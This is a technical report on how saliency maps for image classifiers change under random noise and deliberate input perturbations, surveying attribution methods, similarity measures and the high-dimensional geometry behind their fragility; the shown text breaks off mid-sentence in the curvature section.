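# Adversarial attacks on saliency maps and the sensitivity of explanations to noise

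## What a saliency map is and how it can mislead

A saliency map is a set of scores for how much each input feature mattered to one prediction by a machine-learning model. In an image classifier, the features are pixels, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap laid over the picture. An attribution method is a procedure that computes such a map from a model and an input. Engineers use the maps to debug networks, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests that a map could show a doctor which part of a medical image led to a diagnosis.

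These uses assume a stable link between the map and the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that this assumption may not hold. They changed images by amounts too small for a person to notice. The networks gave the same labels as before, but the maps highlighted different parts of the images.

### The gradient as a map

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, so a network receives it as a vector $x$ of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A classifier uses that vector to compute a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. A final softmax step turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, but attribution methods commonly work on the raw score. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave a reason for using raw scores in a related experiment, which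 is that one can raise the probability of a class merely by lowering the scores of the others.

Their saliency map starts from the linear case. If the score were $S_c(x) = w_c^\top x + b_c$, the size of each weight in $w_c$ would rank the pixels, and the ranking would be the same for every image. A deep network has no such fixed weights. Close to a given image $x_0$, however, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the score by a linear function, whose weights are the gradient

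$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

Each of the gradient's 150,528 entries is the rate at which the score changes when one input number changes and the rest stay fixed. Backpropagation, the layer-by-layer calculation of derivatives also used to train networks, computes them all in one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues then took absolute values and kept the largest of the three colour entries at each pixel, which leaves 50,176 scores to draw for an image of this size. The method only requires a differentiable model.

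The maps tend to highlight the object. Combined with colour segmentation, they located objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest with a top-5 error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, even though the network was trained only on image labels, not object locations. But a large gradient entry shows only that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot, not that the pixel made the image look like a dog. The linear approximation also holds only near $x_0$. The weights are different at a neighbouring image, and the definition doesn't limit how different they can be.

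### Other ways to compute a map

The gradient can also miss inputs that affect the output. Many image networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $\max(z, 0)$. Its derivative is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative, so a unit with negative $z$ contributes nothing to the gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, but the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is zero and a gradient map would assign $x$ no importance, even though it is the only variable.

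**Gradient × input** multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if one set the input to zero. Like the plain gradient, it needs a differentiable model and one backward pass. A linear example from *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows how multiplying by the input changes the meaning of the scores. The capital from two investments is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, so the gradient ranks the second investment first, 10 against 1.05. But suppose, for illustration, that the investor put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second. Gradient × input then gives 105,000 and 10,000, which ranks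 the first investment first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of the next unit of money and gradient × input measures how much of the total came from each investment.

On images, gradient × input usually looks sharper than the gradient, but Ancona and colleagues consider it unclear how much of that sharpness comes from the original image. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) treats the multiplication by the input as a filter that does not depend on the model. Like the gradient, gradient × input can also miss features that matter. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to detect DNA sequences that contain both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, and in the sequence they plotted, gradient × input missed GATA.

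**Integrated gradients**, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with flat regions by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the input:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property known as completeness. The method requires a differentiable model, a choice of baseline, and between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per map. The choice of baseline matters because a black one makes the factor $x_i - x'_i$ zero at every black pixel, so those pixels always score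 zero, however much the network depends on them.

**DeepLIFT**, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, also uses a reference input, but it compares each unit's activation with its activation at the reference and propagates the differences back through the layers in a single pass. It requires access to those layers and a reference that suits the task.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** dispenses with derivatives in its definition. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the output value, call it relevance, and hand it down layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. A unit $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes to each unit $i$ below it a share in proportion to what $i$ contributed on the way up:

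$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of the connection. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. The method requires a model that consists of layers whose activations and weights one can read, but the units need not be differentiable or even continuous. In practice people add a small constant to the denominator so that it cannot vanish. Ancona and colleagues proved that this version equals gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. In such a network, then, whatever upsets the gradient upsets the relevance map as well, despite the different derivation.

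**Grad-CAM** gives up pixel detail. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters all over an image, produces a stack of feature maps $A^k$, each a coarse grid of activations. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight, add up the weighted grids and drop the negative part:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

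with $Z$ the number of cells in the grid. The model must have convolutional layers. In VGG, a widely used image network, the last of them yields a map of 14 × 14 cells, so on a 224-pixel image each cell stands for a block of 16 × 16 pixels.

Many other methods exist, including SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, and maps drawn from the attention weights of transformer networks. The methods often disagree on the same unaltered input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical ordering of the features and 0 means no relation. Researchers testing whether a map changes with the input therefore have to hold the method, the baseline and every other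 setting fixed, or they will count disagreement between methods as instability.

### What counts as a small change

Write the change to the image as a vector $\delta$, so that the new image is $x + \delta$. Two measures of its size dominate the literature. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance,

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2},$$

and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. They can differ enormously. As an illustration, take pixel values that run from 0 to 255 and shift every one of the 150,528 numbers by 8. The ℓ∞ norm is 8 and the ℓ2 norm is about 3,104. Shift one number by 8 and leave the others alone, and both norms are 8. A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that a test allows, and it means nothing without its norm. Ghorbani and colleagues used ℓ∞ because it tightly limits the change to each individual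 feature.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to change a model's output. Szegedy and colleagues first showed in 2013 that such images can fool a network while looking no different to a person. The search for an adversarial example is a prediction attack. An explanation attack must instead change the saliency map while keeping the prediction the same.

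Readers of a robustness claim can easily confuse attacks on the label with attacks on the explanation. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 assigned a probability above 0.9999 to "airliner" and almost none to either animal. The Grad-CAM maps they computed for the two animal classes still marked the right animals, so they concluded that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise. But they had designed the perturbation to change the label and did not search for one that would change the map, so the experiment doesn't show how Grad-CAM fares under an explanation attack.

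### Noise and attack

A saliency map may be robust to random noise but not to a perturbation deliberately chosen to change it. Only robustness to random noise matters for changes caused by a camera sensor or a lossy file format. To measure it, one draws many random perturbations, recomputes the map for each and looks at the typical change. Robustness to a chosen perturbation depends on the worst one within the budget, and random sampling is a poor way to find that. If each of 150,528 input numbers may go up or down by ε, there are 2 to the power 150,528 combinations, and a thousand random draws test only a thousand of them.

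A saliency map that withstands every perturbation within a size limit also withstands any noise within that limit, but a map that withstands random noise may not withstand a deliberate attack of the same size. Ghorbani and colleagues tested both on the same images, using random changes of +ε or −ε to each pixel as the baseline for their attacks. The noise changed the maps locally but left their overall shape largely intact. Attacks with the same ε changed the maps far more and could shift the centre of the highlighted area to another part of the image.

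Someone who controls a model can also alter it so that its maps mislead. The rest of this report covers only changes to the input, with the model held fixed.

### The pathology example

Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate the harm with a hypothetical medical case. A network classifies a pathology image as malignant, and the saliency map highlights one section of the tissue. The clinician concentrates on that section for investigation or treatment, and perhaps starts to look for similar features in other patients. The network also correctly classifies a second image as malignant, but the map highlights a different section, even though the two images look identical to the human eye. Testing the classifier's accuracy would reveal no problem with either image. But if the clinician used the map to choose a biopsy site, the site would change, and someone able to tamper with the image could influence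 where it was.

Their experiments used photographs from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how often it occurs in pathology. Pathology researchers do use such maps. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies layer-wise relevance propagation to networks that classify tissue images, giving every pixel a score between −1 and 1 for or against a class.

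Ghorbani and colleagues do not regard such a case as a failure of the attribution method. Each gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at its own image, and the maps differ because the sensitivities differ. Both maps can be faithful, meaning that they reflect what the output depends on, while the pair lacks stability, the property that similar inputs receive similar maps. The clinician, however, took the map as information about a tumour, when it describes the network's sensitivity at one exact vector of pixel values.

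Anyone who has to rely on a saliency map can start by measuring how much it changes under random noise. This test takes little compute, and a map that fails it is unreliable even without an attacker. The next step is to attack the map to see how much it changes in the worst case. Both results are needed to know what a defence has to achieve, whether it smooths the map, retrains the network or proves a limit on the change. Judging someone else's claim of robustness comes last, because it takes all of these steps to know which method, norm, budget and kind of perturbation the claim covers.

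## Measuring how much a map changes under random noise

A noise test compares an input's saliency map with the maps of slightly noisy copies of that input, using the same model, attribution method and settings.

### The steps of the test

The tester takes a random sample of inputs that the model classifies correctly, then adds noise of a stated kind and size. Ghorbani and colleagues used 512 such images from ImageNet. Random-sign noise changes every input number by exactly +ε or −ε, uniform noise changes each by a random amount between those limits, and Gaussian noise changes each by an amount drawn from a bell curve with a chosen standard deviation. The kind of noise matters even when ε is the same. On a 224 × 224 colour image with ε = 8, random-sign noise has an ℓ2 norm of about 3,104 and uniform noise one of about 1,792, because most of the uniform changes are well below ε in size.

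The tester then discards every copy that the model puts in a different class, since a change in prediction may justify a change in the map. This can remove much of the sample. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added uniform noise of up to ±0.05 to an image and found that the model misclassified about half of the copies. At ±0.06 the share rose to 85%, although the copies still resembled the original. Results based on only the remaining 15% would reflect an unusually stable minority of copies, so the discard rate should be reported with them.

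Kiourti and colleagues also argue that an unchanged label is not enough to count two inputs as similar. A class score can fall a long way before another class overtakes it, so two images with the same label may still produce quite different outputs, and a difference between their maps may reflect the model more than the attribution method. They therefore also require the scores for the predicted class to differ by no more than a set amount, and they train a separate image generator for each input to find such neighbours. This is a lot of work for a routine test, and a simpler precaution is to record how much the class score changed for each noisy copy.

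Before comparing the maps, the tester puts them on a common scale. Otherwise, noise that doubled every score would count as a large change, even though the heatmap would look the same. Ghorbani and colleagues divide the absolute values in each map by their sum, while Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues scale each map to unit norm in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019).

How much a map appears to change can depend on whether pixels are ranked by signed or absolute scores. In a related experiment, Yeh and colleagues compared maps from ResNet-50, an image classifier, with maps from the same network after randomising its final layer. For gradient maps, the rank correlation was 0.17 with signed scores and 0.57 with absolute scores. A pixel whose score changes from strongly positive to strongly negative moves from one end of the signed ranking to the other, but stays near the top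 of the absolute ranking.

The last step is to compute a similarity for each pair of maps and average over copies and images. Some attribution methods, such as SmoothGrad, use random draws of their own, so their maps differ somewhat even without input noise. The tester should measure this difference by also running these methods twice on the unchanged input.

### Measures of similarity

Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score by its rank and correlates the ranks. With $n$ features, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, it equals

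$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation ranges from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones. All ranks count equally, so the order of thousands of background pixels with scores near zero can matter more than the order of the few hundred that a viewer notices. Kendall's rank correlation has the same weakness. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) describes it as the proportion of feature pairs that have the same order in both maps.

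Top-k intersection deals with the background by comparing only the $k$ highest-scoring features in each map and reporting the share that the two maps have in common. But the result depends heavily on $k$, and a highlight that moves by one pixel counts as a complete miss, as does one that moves across the image. The measure also doesn't account for the signs of the scores. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) uses a version called sign agreement, which counts a shared feature only if its score has the same sign in both maps. The paper compares maps from two models, but the formula also applies to maps from two inputs.

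Cosine similarity uses the scores themselves. It is the cosine of the angle between the two maps as vectors,

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{A^\top B}{\|A\|_2\,\|B\|_2},$$

so rescaling a map doesn't affect it. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) prefers it to ℓ2 distance because its range does not depend on the number of input features, which makes results comparable across datasets. Its drawback is a high floor for maps of absolute values. Two unrelated non-negative maps whose scores have a standard deviation equal to their mean have a cosine of about 0.5. Pearson correlation subtracts each map's mean first, which brings the expected value for unrelated maps down to 0. Both measures give most weight to the largest scores, so a few extreme pixels can dominate the result, and neither takes account of where in the image a change occurs.

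The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares the maps patch by patch. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give it as

$$\frac{2\bar A\,\bar B + c}{\bar A^2+\bar B^2+c}\cdot\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c'}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c'},$$

where $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ are the mean scores of the two maps in a patch, var and cov are the variance and covariance of the scores there, and $c$ and $c'$ are small constants. If both maps are grainy, with speckles that fall in different places, the covariance is near zero and so is the index. Binder and colleagues showed that noise alone can therefore produce a very low SSIM. They were studying a test in which low similarity counts as a pass, and grainy gradient maps did well in it. In a noise test low similarity counts as a failure, so the same graininess lowers the result.

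*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that Grad-CAM maps stay structurally similar even after the network is randomised, and attributes this to their low resolution. Low resolution may also explain high similarity between Grad-CAM maps under noise.

The shift of the centre of mass does use position. It is the distance between the balance points of the two maps, with the normalised absolute scores as weights. This measure can miss changes that cancel out. If one bright spot splits into two equal spots that move the same distance left and right, the balance point does not move.

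Some papers also report the mean squared error between maps. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) reports it alongside SSIM and Pearson correlation, using maps normalised to sum to one. In a normalised map of 50,176 pixels, the average score is about 0.00002. Two unrelated maps whose scores vary about as much as their mean would have a mean squared error below one billionth, so a tiny error doesn't show that two maps are similar.

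Research groups also use different measures. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) cites defences that use ℓ1 distance, Pearson correlation or cosine similarity, so their results are hard to compare directly.

### Six pixels on which the measures disagree

As an illustration, take a row of six pixels and two maps that each sum to one:

$$A = (0.05,\ 0.24,\ 0.22,\ 0.21,\ 0.20,\ 0.08)$$

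$$B = (0.08,\ 0.20,\ 0.21,\ 0.22,\ 0.24,\ 0.05)$$

Map $B$ is map $A$ in reverse order. Both highlight the four middle pixels almost evenly. The last column of the table gives the average result for map $A$ and a random shuffle of map $B$.

| Measure | A against B | A against a random shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 intersection | 0% | 33% |
| Top-4 intersection | 100% | 67% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.37 | 0 |
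| Pairs in the same order | 53% | 50% |
| Pearson correlation | 0.92 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| SSIM, one patch, constants left out | 0.92 | 0 |
| Shift of the centre of mass | 0.02 pixels | about 0.3 pixels |

The two brightest pixels in $A$ are the second and third, and in $B$ they are the fifth and fourth, so the top-2 intersection is zero, which is worse than chance. With $k$ = 4 the overlap is complete. The four middle scores lie between 0.20 and 0.24, so small changes can reverse their order while barely affecting measures that use the size of the scores. SSIM also depends on the patch, and it falls to −0.94 when computed over the four middle pixels alone, again without the constants.

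### The random-sign baseline

For a full-size image of 50,176 pixels, two unrelated rankings would share on average about 20 of their top 1,000 pixels, or 2%, by chance. This is because each pixel in the top 1,000 of one ranking has a probability of 1,000/50,176 of being in the top 1,000 of the other.

Ghorbani and colleagues added random-sign noise to their 512 images and measured how much the saliency maps changed for SqueezeNet, a small image classifier. With ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, the average top-1000 intersection between the original and noisy maps was under 30% for gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. On average, more than 700 of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels dropped out of the top group, even though the noise was not designed to change the map. An overlap of 30% would still be fifteen times the level expected by chance.

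Yet the maps kept their overall shape. This is possible because the top-1000 intersection depends on exactly which pixels score highest, while the overall shape depends on where those pixels cluster. Suppose the highlighted object covers 5,000 pixels, and each map's top 1,000 are a new random selection from them. Two such maps would share only about 20% of their top pixels, but both would highlight the same object and their centres would almost coincide.

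Which result matters depends on how people use the map. Changes in which pixels rank highest within an object matter little to someone looking for the part of a photograph that a network relied on, but they matter to someone reading individual features. In a table of medical or financial records, a feature may have no neighbour that means nearly the same thing. Ghorbani and colleagues found that, of their three measures, the shift of the centre of mass agreed best with the change that people perceive. For heatmaps, the top-1000 figure alone therefore overstates how damaging random noise would look to a viewer. The experiment also used one small network, so the 30% figure may not apply to others.

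### The local Lipschitz estimate

The measures so far compare two maps without regard to how far apart the inputs are. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the map by the change in the input and look for the largest ratio near $x$:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the map at $x$. The name comes from Lipschitz continuity, the property that such a ratio stays below some fixed number. No value of $\hat L$ is good or bad in itself, and doubling every score in a map doubles it, so comparisons between methods need maps on a common scale. For data with categories in place of continuous numbers, where adding noise makes little sense, they take the maximum only over other real examples in the test set that lie within ε of $x$.

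They estimated the ratio with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next point to try. Their figures therefore describe poor cases they searched for, not the effect of typical noise. They also added Gaussian noise to an image of a handwritten digit. The classifier's probability for the digit barely changed, but the maps varied considerably. The maps from occlusion and LIME changed most. Occlusion covers parts of the image and records the effect on the output, while LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input.

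In the search experiments, every method's explanations changed significantly, and LIME's changed most. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that methods that treat the model as a black box are less stable than those that use its gradients. Their search made 200 evaluations for most methods but only 40 for LIME and for SHAP, another black-box method. A shorter search usually finds a smaller maximum, so this difference probably made the black-box methods look more stable. However, LIME samples its altered copies of the input at random, which may cause some of its apparent instability.

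Gradient maps could also be unstable. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found an almost identical image with a strikingly different gradient map, even though a ResNet gave both images the same label with nearly the same probability (0.7308 for the original and 0.7307 for the new image). The search took too much computation to repeat on many images of that size, so this example shows that such pairs exist, but not how common they are.

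### Max-sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues drop the division and take the largest change in the map within a radius $r$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \|\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)\|.$$

Sarpong and Commey describe max-sensitivity as a standard measure. It never exceeds $r$ times the largest Lipschitz ratio within radius $r$, and it can stay finite when that ratio is unbounded. For example, the gradient of a single ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 where its input crosses zero. Two points 0.001 apart on either side of the jump give a ratio of 1,000, and two points 0.0001 apart give 10,000, but the max-sensitivity is 1 in both cases.

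Max-sensitivity is usually estimated with random noise. Yeh and colleagues drew 50 random points within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and kept the largest change in the map, which can only underestimate the true maximum. They scaled the maps to unit norm, so a distance of 0 means the maps are identical, 1.41 means they are at right angles and 2 means they are exact opposites. On ImageNet, they report an average of 1.16 for gradient × input, equivalent to a cosine similarity of about 0.33, and 0.93 for integrated gradients. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the input, lowered these averages to 0.59 and 0.48, but on CIFAR-10 it left the figure for gradient × input at 1.15.

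Other papers use the same name for a different calculation. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) also takes 50 samples at a radius of 0.1, but it measures the largest change in any single entry of the map, so its values are not comparable with those of Yeh and colleagues. Both versions can require a lot of computation. If each integrated gradients map takes 300 gradient calculations, 50 samples take 15,000 for each image tested.

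A method that returned the same map for every input would have a max-sensitivity of zero. Yeh and colleagues therefore report max-sensitivity together with infidelity, the average squared error of using the map's scores to predict how the model's output changes under larger perturbations.

### The constant-shift test

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, test a different kind of change. They add the same vector $m$ to every input and adjust the network so that it makes no difference. If a unit in the first layer computes $w^\top x + b$, they replace its bias $b$ by $b - w^\top m$. The unit then has the same value for the shifted input as it had for the original one,

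$$w^\top(x+m) + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b,$$

and so does everything above it. In their main experiment, on handwritten digits, one network received pixel values from 0 to 1 and its twin received values from −1 to 0. Both had an accuracy of 98.3%.

Gradient maps were identical for the two networks because their weights were the same. Gradient × input gave different maps. For example, a black pixel with a gradient of 3 scores 3 × 0 = 0 in the first coding and 3 × (−1) = −3 in the second. Layer-wise relevance propagation also failed. Integrated gradients failed with an all-zero baseline but passed with a black-image baseline, which shifted from 0 to −1 with the data. When Kindermans and colleagues used a checkerboard pattern as $m$, integrated gradients failed even with the black baseline, and the checkerboard appeared in the map. SmoothGrad passed or failed depending on the method it averaged.

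Input invariance is a proposed requirement that a map respond to a transformation of the input only as much as the model does. The two networks in the test made the same predictions, so under this requirement their maps should have matched too. But the networks are different functions of their input vectors. Dombrowski and colleagues note that the test requires changing the network's biases, whereas changing only the input does not.

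A baseline of zeros is a black image in the first coding and a white one in the second, so integrated gradients compares the digit with black in one case and with white in the other. The two maps can therefore differ and both be correct. Adding $m$ to the baseline as well leaves the difference $x - x'$ and the gradients along the path unchanged, so integrated gradients passes the test for every $m$, including the checkerboard.

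That answers the objection to the formula but not the practical concern. Kindermans and colleagues point out that the method leaves the choice of baseline to the user, who may not know what it implies, and that mistakes are harder to spot in audio or text than in a picture. Someone who reads a heatmap over a photograph assumes it describes the photograph, and would not expect it to depend on whether the software stores black as 0 or −1. That reader can reasonably demand invariance, and fixing the coding and stating the baseline mostly meets that demand.

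Passing the test says little about noise. Gradient maps pass it exactly, yet they lost most of their top 1,000 pixels under random-sign noise.

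## Why maps with many dimensions are unstable

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility of saliency maps to deep networks' large number of input dimensions and the nonlinearity of the score. With many dimensions, small errors in individual coordinates add up. Nonlinearity matters because a linear score would have the same gradient at every input, so no perturbation could change the gradient.

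### Small errors in many coordinates

Suppose, as an illustration, that the map of a 224 × 224 colour image is a vector of length 1. It has $d$ = 150,528 entries, so a typical entry has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ = 0.0026. Now add an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ = 0.0026 to every entry. The squares of the errors add up, so the error vector has a length of about

$$\sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.0026 \times 388 \approx 1.01,$$

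which is as long as the map itself. It is also almost perpendicular to the map, because errors of either sign largely cancel when one projects them onto a fixed direction. The map and the error therefore form two sides of a right-angled triangle, and the noisy map is the third side. The angle θ between the original map and the noisy one satisfies

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2 d}},$$

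so the map has turned by about 45 degrees. In a map of length 1 with only 100 entries, the same error per entry would turn it by 1.5 degrees.

This comparison keeps σ fixed while $d$ grows. As a map of length 1 gains entries, they get smaller, so a fixed error becomes larger relative to them. If the error were always 1% of a typical entry, the map would turn by about 0.6 degrees in any number of dimensions. Many dimensions are therefore a problem only if the errors do not shrink along with the entries.

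Independent errors also average out over neighbouring pixels. Suppose the true scores are constant within blocks of 16 × 16 pixels. Averaging the noisy map over each block leaves those scores unchanged but divides the error by 16, so the noise turns the map by less than 4 degrees instead of 45. This may be why, in experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, random-sign noise replaced most of the top 1,000 pixels without changing the overall shape of the maps. Real errors at neighbouring pixels are unlikely to be fully independent, so averaging would remove less of them.

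### From a change in the input to a change in the map

In a noise test, nobody adds errors to the map directly. They arise because the gradient at $x + \delta$ differs from the gradient at $x$. For a small perturbation, a first-order Taylor expansion of the gradient gives

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

The matrix $H$ is the Hessian of the score. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the gradient entry for feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ changes. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the Hessian has about 22.7 billion entries, but subtracting one gradient from another gives an estimate of $H\delta$ without computing them. In a linear model, the Hessian is zero.

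How far the gradient moves depends on the direction of $\delta$ as well as its length. The Hessian is symmetric, so it has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors, and it multiplies a perturbation along the $i$-th of them by an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. Among all perturbations of ℓ2 length $r$, the worst lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue in absolute terms and changes the gradient by $r\,|\lambda_{\max}|$. A random perturbation spreads over all the eigenvectors, so it typically changes the gradient by

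$$r\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If all the eigenvalues have the same absolute value, the worst perturbation changes the gradient map no more than a random one of the same size. If only one of the 150,528 eigenvalues is nonzero, the worst perturbation changes the map 388 times as much as a random one. A gradient map can therefore pass a noise test and still change a great deal under an attack of the same size.

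### The one-unit model

Ghorbani and colleagues work through the simplest model whose gradient can change, a single set of weights followed by a nonlinear function $g$:

$$S = g(w^\top x), \qquad \nabla S = g'(w^\top x)\,w, \qquad H = g''(w^\top x)\,ww^\top.$$

Multiplying the Hessian by $\delta$ and dividing by the gradient gives the relative change in the score of feature $i$:

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = \frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\;w^\top\delta.$$

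If each input number can change by at most ε, $w^\top\delta$ is largest when $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every term of the sum is then positive, and the total is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the terms cancel, and the typical size of the total is $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$.

The ratio of these two totals is at most $\sqrt{d}$, or 388 for an image of this size. It reaches this maximum when all the weights have the same absolute value. The ratio would be about 310 if the weights followed a bell curve centred on zero, and about 32 if only 1,000 of them were nonzero and those were equal. A chosen perturbation therefore has a larger advantage over a random one when the model spreads its weights more evenly over the pixels.

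Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the relative change in the map grows with the dimension of the input. They assume that $g'$ and $g''$ do not depend on the dimension, because preprocessing and regularisation usually keep the ℓ2 norms of $x$ and $w$ fixed. The conclusion also depends on measuring the attacker's budget in the ℓ∞ norm. A limit of ε per input number allows a perturbation of ℓ2 length $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, so an attacker can make a longer perturbation in a larger image. With a fixed ℓ2 length, the best perturbation points along $w$ and has the same effect in any dimension, while the typical effect of a random perturbation falls as $1/\sqrt{d}$. The gap between attack and noise can therefore grow with dimension under either norm, but the attack itself becomes stronger only under the ℓ∞ budget.

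### Why one unit is not enough

The right-hand side of the formula for the relative change does not contain $i$, so every feature's score changes by the same factor. The whole heatmap becomes brighter or darker, but the order of the pixels stays the same. Normalised to sum to one, the one-unit map is $|w_i|/\|w\|_1$ at every input. The one-unit model therefore cannot reproduce the drops in top-1000 intersection and rank correlation that Ghorbani and colleagues measured. It shows that the length of a gradient can be sensitive to the input, but a saliency map misleads a viewer when its direction changes.

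For the direction to change, the model needs at least two units with different weights. The appendix to their paper analyses a network with one hidden layer, for which

$$S = \sum_j v_j\,g(w_j^\top x), \qquad \nabla S = \sum_j v_j\,g'(w_j^\top x)\,w_j.$$

The gradient is a mixture of the units' weight vectors, and the slopes $g'$ set the proportions. A perturbation that changes the slopes by different factors therefore turns the gradient. If two units have perpendicular weight vectors and contribute equally, halving the slope of one turns the gradient by about 18 degrees. Ghorbani and colleagues show that when all the weight vectors are perpendicular, a perturbation of a given ℓ2 length changes the gradient the most if it points along the weight vector of the unit with the largest $|v_j\,g''(w_j^\top x)|\,\|w_j\|_2^2$. This perturbation changes only that unit's contribution.

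The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is a more extreme example, in which the map turns completely while the output stays the same. For positive inputs, a network can compute it with two ReLUs:

$$\max(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

At the input (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), because a small increase in the first number raises the maximum and a small increase in the second does not change it. At (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each number by only 0.01 turns the gradient by 90 degrees and moves all the importance from the first feature to the second.

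Normalising the maps does not remove this change, and both maps are faithful. The example has only two dimensions, so instability does not require a high-dimensional input. It can occur wherever a network switches from relying on one feature to relying on another. Image networks such as VGG contain many of these switches because their pooling layers output the largest of a few neighbouring activations.

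### The curvature bound

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same effect geometrically. The inputs that receive a given score form a surface, or in two dimensions a contour line like those on a map of hills. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point. If the gradient's direction changes a lot over a short step along the surface, the surface must bend sharply there.

The principal curvatures measure this bending. Each point has $d - 1$ of them, one for each of a set of mutually perpendicular directions along the surface. Each curvature is the rate at which the line perpendicular to the surface turns as one moves in that direction. On a sphere of radius $R$, every principal curvature has size $1/R$, and on a flat surface they are all zero.

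The theorem applies to the normalised gradient map $h(x) = \nabla S(x)/\|\nabla S(x)\|_2$. For two nearby inputs $p$ and $p_0$ with the same score,

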